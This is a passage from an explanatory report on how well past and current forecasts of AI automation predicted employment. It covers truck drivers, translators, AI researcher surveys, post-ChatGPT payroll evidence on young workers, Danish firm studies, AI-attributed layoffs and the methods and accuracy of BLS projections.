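In the 2010s, many writers expected trucking to be the first large-scale use of self-driving vehicles. Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a 0.79 probability of automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027.

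That forecast concerned only capability, and its date has not arrived. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the US company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025. Driving on a few well-mapped motorways covers only part of truckers' work. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, researchers expected truck driving to become automatable later than the 2016 group had.

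Employment of heavy truck drivers rose while the predictions were being made. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.80 million in 2008, 1.96 million in 2018 and 2.03 million in 2019. It had projected growth of 12.9 per cent for 2008–18, but employment grew 8.9 per cent. Total employment growth fell short of its projection by about as much, so the Bureau was nearly right about truck drivers' growth relative to other occupations. For 2019–29 it projected growth of 1.5 per cent.

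Some forecasts also exaggerated how many jobs were at stake. Handel notes that writers often cited about three million drivers, a total that includes people who drive delivery vans or sell goods from their vehicles. Heavy truck drivers held 1.7 million jobs in the count Handel uses. Even that figure includes drivers of cement trucks, who do not travel the long motorway routes that suit self-driving vehicles best. A forecast that was correct about motorway freight could therefore overstate the effect on employment severalfold. Truckers also do tasks other than driving, which a self-driving vehicle does not do.

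### Translators

Of these occupations, translators are the hardest case for inferring job losses directly from AI capability. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2024 AI would translate most kinds of text about as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages. Current language models meet that standard in widely spoken languages, so the forecast was good. But the standard was lower than professional quality, which is mainly what people pay translators for.

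Anyone with a web browser could use machine translation for free, yet employment of translators grew by 49.4 per cent between 2008 and 2018, more than twice the official projection. Handel attributes the demand to globalisation, which gave more businesses a reason to translate. Cheap machine translation may have helped by making it worthwhile for businesses to deal with foreign customers, but the figures are not enough to confirm this.

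The number of translators in the employer survey almost tripled in 1999–2009, when the occupation gained about 26,000 jobs. It gained about 25,000 in 2008–18, so percentage growth slowed mainly because the starting number was larger, which suggests that the slowdown was not an early effect of automation. The Bureau made its projection of a further 20 per cent growth by 2029 before language models had improved machine translation further.

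Headcounts could miss a good deal of displacement among translators. The official category combines translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech, and software could reduce demand for one while demand for the other grew. Many translators are also freelancers, and a freelancer who corrects machine translations for half the old rate per word still counts as employed. A forecast that translators would earn less could therefore be right even if a forecast that their number would fall was wrong.

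### The order that AI researchers expected

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks and jobs. In 2016 they invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. For each question, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778.

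The table lists the 2016 forecasts in order, with how the 2023 respondents changed them and the position in December 2026.

| Task or job | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Within ten years | Robots fold clothes, but the test includes an employee's speed |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Within ten years | Language models do this |
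| Truck driver | 2027 | Later than in 2016 | Driverless on some routes |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later than in 2016 | Machines do parts of the job |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than in 2016 | Robots assist surgeons |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2060 | 2045 | AI does this |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Earlier than in 2016 | AI does a growing share of the work |

Mathematics was the largest error. The 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers, shop staff and surgeons before it could produce publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The 2023 respondents were also far off, although they had already seen ChatGPT. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart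 and colleagues, 2024), they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026, three years after the survey.

AI learned to write essays at about the time respondents predicted in 2016, or somewhat earlier. Their forecast for AI research was much too late. They expected the job to outlast surgery by decades, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

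The respondents disagreed far more about timing than about order. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to match shop staff in 10 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 20. Estimates for matching AI researchers ranged from 80 years in the European group to 124 in the North American group. All three regional groups placed truck drivers and shop staff first, surgeons next and AI researchers last, but their agreement evidently did not mean the order was right.

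The way the questions were asked may also explain part of the order. People gave much later dates for whole occupations than for tasks. In 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. They placed the job of AI researcher last, but expected AI to write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference much sooner, in 19 years, and before it could prove publishable theorems. The format of the answers also mattered. People who named a year for each probability expected machines to match humans at all tasks in 17 years, while people who named a probability for each year expected it to take 34.

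AI researchers may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. When the 2023 survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs. Computer programmers now rank first in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. The researchers may have chosen their own field because they knew in detail how hard their work was and knew less about what electricians or shop assistants do, but the survey data can't confirm this.

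The forecasts have moved in both directions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the later surveys, report that 15 of 18 comparable forecasts had moved later than in 2016 and three had moved earlier. But between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, most moved earlier. In a July 2025 reply on AlexChalk's forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon.

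These dates predict when automation will become feasible, not when jobs will be lost. The later surveys told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year. For mechanical telephone switching, 89 years passed between feasibility and the end of the last job.

### Moravec's observation

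The researchers' order contradicts an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they require an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult, but it requires less computation.

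Mathematics most clearly supports Moravec's observation that abstract reasoning is easier to automate than physical skill. In 2023 researchers expected a robot to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040, and AI to prove publishable theorems five years later. AI was proving theorems by 2026, while electricians still wire houses. A forecaster who had relied on Moravec in 2013 would also have doubted Frey and Osborne's high automation-risk score for roofers and low score for writers.

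Household robots also fit the pattern, though less neatly. Robot vacuum cleaners first went on sale in 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Vacuuming is a significant part of the job, but the robots don't do beds, bathrooms or stairs. Fast food is weaker evidence. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that made 350 hamburgers an hour and would supposedly pay for itself within a year. Some writers concluded that fast food employment could fall by a quarter to a half by around 2030, but it rose by 30 per cent between 2008 and 2018. If the machine worked as its makers said, the obstacle was adoption or demand, which Moravec's observation doesn't cover.

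Other parts of the record do not fit Moravec's account. He counted perception among the hard skills, yet software recognised images and transcribed speech well years before it could do research mathematics. CheXNet preceded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by nine years. Some kinds of reasoning were also hard to automate. Computers beat people decades ago at board games, which have fixed rules and goals, but open-ended reasoning came much later. Welding was one of the earliest uses of industrial robots. Robots can handle objects well if they always arrive in the same place. They have more trouble with unpredictable surroundings, which is close to the bottleneck that Frey and Osborne described.

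Another explanation for the recent order is the amount of training data. Language models learned from an enormous supply of existing text, and no comparable record exists of manual work. If this explanation is right, the gap between AI's reasoning and its ability to handle objects could shrink once robots have collected enough experience. Moravec's evolutionary explanation gives less reason to expect that.

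Employment follows Moravec's division only loosely. Among the occupations on Handel's list, most of the steepest falls from 2008 to 2018 were in work done at a desk or on the phone: telemarketers, programmers, journalists and ticket agents. Employment of janitors and landscapers held steady. But financial advisers, customer service representatives and translators also work mainly with words and numbers, and their employment grew by 30 to 49 per cent, so a 2008 forecast based on Moravec's observation would have been wrong about them.

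## Employment in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

Most tests of the older forecasts end before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models can now do much of the work in programming, customer service and other office jobs, and economists have several years of records to check for losses. In US payroll data, total employment in the most exposed occupations has kept growing, but employment of their youngest workers has fallen. Researchers mostly accept that pattern but disagree about its cause.

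### Payroll records to June 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls covering more than 26 million workers at US firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations and used GPT-4's version of the 2023 exposure scores to sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

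The sample shows no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent, similar to the growth for people their age in other jobs.

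The study's headline figure, a shortfall of 19 per cent, combines the two changes for young workers:

1. Start with 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones.
2. By June 2026 there are 89 in exposed occupations and 110 in less exposed ones.
3. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would also have 110.
4. They are 21 short, and 21 / 110 = 19 per cent.

Nearly half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in other jobs, so employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by less than 19 per cent. Some of that growth may be young people who looked for an exposed job, failed to find one and took something else. The calculation would count them twice, once as missing from the exposed group and once as an addition to the comparison group.

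The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, but the number of jobs involved is still small. Workers of this age hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and 57 per cent of these workers were in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall equals at most about 1.2 per cent of all jobs.

Young workers left or lost their jobs less often after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Differences in hiring account for the employment gap between these occupations. Base pay grew at similar rates in exposed and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

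### Education, surveys and missing job titles

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing employment growth among young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, controlling for other occupational characteristics. The table gives the difference in growth in percentage points.

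| Estimate allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also made little difference, but controlling for education cut the estimate by at least half. With all three controls, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out either no gap or most of the original gap.

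If graduate occupations did badly because the pandemic damaged young people's education, or because demand for graduates weakened for some reason other than AI, the estimate should allow for education, and AI's share of the gap is at most the smaller figure. But language models are best at knowledge that people learn from books and lectures. If that is why firms hire fewer graduates, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also point out that among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which worse college teaching cannot explain.

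The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations is much smaller in national survey data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 2.2 percentage points in the Census Bureau's large annual American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 13.2 points in the ADP payroll records. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young employment in the survey grew faster in the most exposed occupations.

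Part of the discrepancy may come from the Census Bureau's 2024 change to how it weights the survey's respondents. Without weights, the survey's gap rises to 4.7 points, but this closes less than a quarter of the distance to the ADP figure. ADP's clients are also larger than the average US firm, and exposed occupations are overrepresented in the sample. If young people have moved to small or new firms outside the sample, the ADP records would show job losses when those people had only changed employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that government administrative records show the same pattern by age and industry, and they warn against applying the size of their estimate to the whole economy.

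Another weakness is that job titles are missing for about 30 per cent of the workers. The researchers filled many of the gaps from each person's earlier or later records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 per cent with this method and by 8 per cent without it.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The main challenge to an AI explanation is timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) extends to October 2025 the unemployment claims data that Frank had earlier used to test a decade of exposure scores. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than those in unexposed ones such as construction, and the pandemic widened the gap because office staff could work from home. The gap began shrinking quickly in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and has disappeared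 in some quarters since 2023. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off, although AI was spreading and improving.

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, and Frank and colleagues found that the difference in risk followed the rate. Once they controlled for interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's release added less than 0.001 to the share of variation explained. When they left interest rates out, the same data showed a large and highly significant effect of exposure after the release. A researcher who only compares exposed jobs before and after November 2022 could therefore attribute the effect of rising interest rates to AI.

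A study of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles found that graduates from 2021 onwards started AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses overlapped most with what language models can do found work sooner, and they earned more in their first job if it was highly exposed. This suggests that employers still want those skills.

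In the ADP records, too, the decline began before November 2022. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022 it was back at roughly its 2018–19 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a temporary boom would have returned it to that level but no lower, whereas it has fallen about 17 points below. The decline also continued after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

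Their test for interest rates is less convincing than this argument from timing. Its measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, such as construction. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on technology companies and other office employers.

Both sides can be right about their own data. Unemployment claims mostly count people who have lost a job, and new graduates without work usually cannot claim, while the ADP gap comes from people whom firms did not hire. Claims could therefore level off while hiring of young people kept falling. The claims data also cover only 22 broad occupation groups and do not separate age groups. The LinkedIn data do cover new graduates, but the data on job starts end in December 2024, and the ADP gap kept widening for another 18 months.

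Frank and colleagues make a strong case that something other than ChatGPT started the deterioration, but their evidence on why it lasted is weaker. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom explain less each year as the gap widens, but AI is only one of the remaining possible causes. Remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners, and a cohort with disrupted schooling is still entering the labour market.

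### Two Danish studies with different answers

If AI is responsible, firms that use it should hire fewer people than similar firms that do not. Denmark is a good place to test this because researchers can link surveys of AI use to government records of every job.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, journalists and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. It found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations by December 2024, and its estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 2 per cent.

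Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adopting firms were not driving the decline. Chatbot users' work did change. About 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and in workplaces with an active chatbot policy about 17 per cent of users took on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

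*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, reaches a different result. Employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 was about 6 per cent below its projected path after two years and 11 per cent below it by late 2025, relative to firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. The study identified AI use from an official survey and projected each firm's employment from its path in 2021 and 2022.

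Like the 19 per cent from ADP, this figure measures a shortfall from an expected path, not a fall in headcount. A firm with 100 employees that had been growing by 4 per cent a year would, at that rate, have about 112 three years later. If it still had 100, it would be 11 per cent below that path, although its headcount had not fallen.

The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment was about 15 per cent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Firms hired less but did not dismiss more, so the number of staff with less than two years' service fell to roughly a quarter below trend. Employment at adopters was 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in other occupations. Young graduates were affected more than others. Wages were not affected.

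Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm may adopt AI and decide to hire less as parts of the same plan. In addition, firms that grew unusually fast during the pandemic recovery of 2021 and 2022 would probably have slowed down anyway. Comparing firms within an industry removes a slowdown that affects the whole industry, but not one that mainly affects its fastest growers. If those firms also adopted AI sooner, some of the 11 per cent would be ordinary slowing.

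The extra year of data explains only part of the difference between the Danish studies, because the central bank's estimate was already about 6 per cent after two years. The comparison groups probably matter more. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to support chatbot use, so Humlum and Vestergaard were partly comparing users with other users. This would make an effect look smaller. An average over workplaces of every size could also hide a decline limited to small firms.

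Even if the central bank's result is correct, the effect is too small to change total employment in Denmark. Industries more exposed to AI lost jobs relative to others, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that difference. The rest arose because exposed industries had more shrinking firms, including some that had not adopted AI.

The evidence is against a strong version of the claim that those other firms stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they hardly use it yet. In a randomised experiment described by Frank and colleagues, employers who learned how much white-collar work AI could do raised their estimates of what it could do but did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

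### Evidence from other countries and firms

Other comparisons also find little or no effect on total employment, while some find a visible effect on junior staff. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, while a British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior jobs. Research at the European Central Bank, reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026), compared firms that use AI with firms that do not, allowing for size, age and profitability, and found that AI was not yet replacing jobs. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) likewise reports no large-scale fall in headcount among the largest US companies up to 2025.

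These results are consistent with the ADP study, which also found no overall decline. A company can keep its headcount steady while replacing fewer of the juniors who leave or are promoted, and a comparison of total staff would not show this change.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, studied junior staff using the online résumés of workers at large firms in the United States and the European Union up to October 2025. Early-career employment fell in both places after 2022, and it fell more in occupation groups more exposed to AI. The declines were about the same size in both places once the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms. Similar losses under different labour laws suggest a shared cause, which could be AI, but interest rates rose in both places too. Online résumés also cover some occupations much better than others.

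The best attempt to isolate AI's effect is *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies programmers. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways, so the paper combines adoption records with firms' purchasing cycles, which were fixed in advance and do not depend on current hiring plans. Large firms that adopted the tools hired fewer entry-level software engineers, with no clear change for other junior technical jobs. This is firmer evidence of cause than a comparison of occupations, but it concerns one occupation at large firms. Engineers they did not hire may have found work at smaller companies or in other technical jobs.

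### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The figures most often reported in the news come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tracks the job cuts employers announce, along with their stated reasons. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), reports that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, and 214,218 since Challenger began counting such cuts separately in 2023. The eleven-month total is 21 per cent of all cuts announced in that period and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

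Technology companies made most of the early announcements that cited AI. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers were also prominent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

These numbers are weak evidence of displacement, partly because they record the reasons employers give for job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that nobody independently checks what caused each cut. Employers have reason to blame AI rather than weak sales or earlier overhiring, because it makes the cuts look like progress, and Frank and colleagues describe a debate about such "AI washing". Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources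 Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse.

The monthly totals also swing too sharply to reflect the spread of a technology. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026). The published totals imply only about 8,700 for August to October combined, then almost 21,000 in November alone. A few large announcements probably determine each month's figure.

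An announced cut may also be years away or never happen. Blumenfeld cites Procter & Gamble, which said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. If many of those workers retire or leave in the meantime, the company may lay off few people. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41 per cent lower than in the first eleven months of 2025, and the US unemployment rate was 4 per cent in November, although employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

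The count can also understate AI's effect on employment, because it leaves out reduced hiring, the main change in the ADP and Danish records. Challenger also classifies cuts by industry, not occupation, so even an accurate count would give little evidence of which occupations are displaced first.

### Which occupations, ages and firms moved first

Freelance writing was among the first kinds of work to decline. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing jobs on an online platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found a sharp drop in demand for freelance writing and translation, and a 24 per cent rise in demand for machine-learning programming. Freelancers probably felt the change early because a client can switch to AI with the next order, without dismissing anyone. Official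 counts of employees exclude freelancers, so they would not show this decline.

Among employees, the losses appeared in young people's jobs in software development, customer support and other exposed office work. The exposure scores predicted the broad direction correctly, but they are a poor guide to individual occupations. In the ADP records, about 30 per cent of occupations in the most exposed fifth employed more 22- to 25-year-olds in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

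Age has mattered more than occupation. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, the estimated shortfall for workers aged 26 to 30 was 5 to 7 percentage points, less than half the shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25. For workers over 30, it was close to zero. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extended to age 30. Earlier technologies had the opposite pattern. Long-serving telephone operators did worse than the young women who would have replaced them, and over a century and a half, losses from new technology grew with age.

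Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and complements the judgement that comes from practice. They found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on practice. But the first pattern disappears when they control for education, so it is not evidence for their explanation over a general weakness in graduate hiring. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because they are more often looking for a first job.

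The order among firms depends on whether it is measured by adoption or employment. Large firms adopted AI first. In the European Central Bank's survey, almost 90 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 60 per cent of firms with fewer than ten. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that US public companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than others to buy the business version of ChatGPT.

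In Denmark, however, headcount fell below trend only at small firms that adopted AI. Large adopters moved staff from exposed to less exposed occupations and kept their total headcount on trend. This also fits the US evidence on programmers, since a large firm can hire fewer junior engineers and more people in other roles. Small firms have fewer other jobs to offer, which may be why the same change reduces their total headcount.

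In a survey reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), almost two-thirds of managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. Managers who expected to hire fewer people were more common at large firms, and they mentioned entry-level staff more often than experienced staff.

### Automating use compared with exposure

Anthropic's data on how people use Claude might give a better forecast than exposure scores because they separate automating use, when someone hands over a task, from augmenting use, when someone works with the model on a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues related employment growth to three measures at once: how far use in an occupation is automating, how far it is augmenting, and the total amount of use. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

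| Age | Automating use | Augmenting use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | **−9.8** | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | **−3.6** | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | **+2.4** | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | **−3.7** |

Among workers under 30, only AI use that automates tasks, rather than augmenting the worker, predicted a decline in employment. A later set of AI conversations gave almost the same result. The decline linked to automating use shrinks steadily with age, a pattern that interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce. Occupations with much automating use include accountants, receptionists and, in the later data, customer service representatives. Chief executives ranked high for augmenting use in both sets.

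Automating use is therefore a better predictor of falling youth employment than the amount of AI use. It is less certain that it predicts better than the exposure scores, because the researchers did not include the 2023 scores in the same test or account for education in it. The classification also gives odd results. In the first set of data, general maintenance and repair workers had one of the highest shares of augmenting use, although Claude cannot do physical repairs, presumably because a few conversations determined the share. Dropping occupations with little use did not change the overall pattern.

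The measure also comes too late to count as a forecast. The first set of conversations dates from early 2025, more than two years after the employment changes began, and the later sets run into 2026. Firms that had already stopped hiring juniors may have given more of the juniors' tasks to AI, so the decline may have partly caused the automating use. A fair test would compare the current automating shares with employment in the years that follow.

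## Current forecasts and their results so far

Forecasts about today's AI have had little time to succeed or fail. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which has made projections for decades, publishes the most detailed ones. Every year it projects employment in about 830 occupations ten years ahead. Company executives, forecasting platforms and AI researchers have made bolder forecasts, and for some occupations their forecasts are the opposite of BLS's.

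### How BLS makes a ten-year projection

Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes the steps:

1. BLS projects the population, the labour force and total output.
2. It estimates how much households, foreign buyers and others will buy from each industry.
3. It calculates how many workers each industry will need to produce that much.
4. It divides each industry's jobs among occupations, using a table called the National Employment Matrix. In 2019, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8 per cent of workers in scheduled air transport.

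BLS can account for new technology in the last step. Suppose an insurance industry employs 1,000,000 people, 8 per cent of them in customer service. If BLS expects the industry's employment to grow by 5 per cent but chatbots to cut the customer service share to 7 per cent, it projects that customer service jobs will fall from 80,000 to 73,500.

BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so its method cannot produce mass unemployment, and jobs lost in some occupations have to be gained in others. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. In the technical note to *Employment Projections*, BLS economists warn that their methods would probably not give reasonable results if progress were much faster. They would need data on how much AI raises productivity in each industry, which they don't have. An equal rise in every industry would not change their employment figures,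 because the same number of people would produce more.

BLS therefore presents its figures as what would happen under these assumptions, not as a prediction. In the news release for its *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the changes instead of the exact values, which makes the projections closer to a forecast of the order of occupations than of the size of each change.

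### How AI entered the projections

BLS staff can adjust the occupational shares when they expect a change that past data don't reflect. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes two earlier decisions. In the early 2000s digital cameras were clearly replacing film, so staff projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014. It fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s staff made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because they expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

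Machovec and colleagues chose both examples, and other BLS projections have been less accurate. Atalay notes that in 2010 BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow 7 per cent over the next decade, but it fell by almost half.

According to a BLS presentation, the agency's staff used published AI exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations to research. They then considered whether demand for each occupation's work would grow enough to offset the time AI saves. The table gives some of the resulting projections for 2023–33, based on information available in June 2024.

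| Occupation | Projected change | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Strong demand for software, including AI systems |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | Older clients prefer a human adviser |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Someone must check AI's output |
| Paralegals | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
| Credit analysts | −3.9% | AI can produce credit reports |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | AI can estimate damage from photographs |
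| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | AI can do core tasks |
| Car damage appraisers | −9.2% | The same damage-assessment software |

The exposure scores determined which occupations received attention, but judgments about demand determined the order. These judgments are the weakest part of the method because they rest mostly on industry surveys and expert opinion. BLS expected no occupation in the table to lose as much as a tenth of its jobs in ten years.

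BLS's projections also agree with the observed exposure scores in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). Some of that agreement may be circular, because BLS used related scores to choose which occupations to study.

### How accurate earlier projections were

BLS checks its old projections against outcomes. The table combines BLS's *Occupational Projections*, which summarizes four evaluations, with the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22 and for 2014–24. The last two give the direction score for broad occupational groups instead of individual occupations.

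| Period | Direction right | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 2004–14 | 82% | 13% | 3% |
| 2006–16 | 78% | 10% | 4% |
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10% | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% |

The errors in total growth mostly come from recessions and recoveries, which BLS does not try to predict. Its direction scores are high, but high scores are easy to get because most occupations grow in most decades. Between 2014 and 2024 only 4 of the 22 broad groups shrank, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82 per cent of the time. Predicting which occupations will grow faster than average is harder, and in the four older evaluations BLS was right only 52 to 58 per cent of the time.

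BLS also compares its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. For each occupation it takes the gap between the forecast share and the actual share, then adds up the gaps. For 2014–24 the total was 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive forecast. Half of the naive figure, about 10.5 per cent, is the proportion of workers who would have had to change occupation to turn the 2014 job mix into the 2024 one. BLS's total error was only 7 per cent smaller than the naive forecast's, and its projections were closer for 475 of 820 occupations. The reduction was similar for 2008–18 and smaller for 2012–22. Changes in how statisticians classify jobs account for some of the remaining error.

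BLS was more accurate than the naive forecast in the areas that automation has affected most. Its error for 2014–24 was 0.29 percentage points in production work, against 0.84 for the naive forecast, and 1.44 in office support, against 2.07. BLS seems to have foreseen the decline in office support but expected less than a third of it. Its largest error was 2.17 points, for managers. The naive forecast was slightly more accurate there, and was also more accurate for healthcare support and transport.

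Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS's largest errors involve new technology. It projected that employment of data scientists would grow by 23 per cent, but the actual growth was 553 per cent.

Atalay found that BLS's projections explained 25.6 per cent of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed between 2010 and 2019, and Frey and Osborne's scores explained 18.5 per cent. The correlations were about 0.51 and 0.43 in absolute value. The correlation for the scores is much higher than Coelli and Borland and others found, probably in part because Atalay used broad occupations, such as one that combines therapists, nurses and veterinarians. Averaging over many jobs removes much of the random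 variation.

Adding the scores to BLS's projections explained a further 8.3 per cent of the variation. An automation ranking can therefore improve a forecast that already accounts for demand and past trends, although Atalay tested this on years that had already passed.

### The 18 occupations BLS flagged

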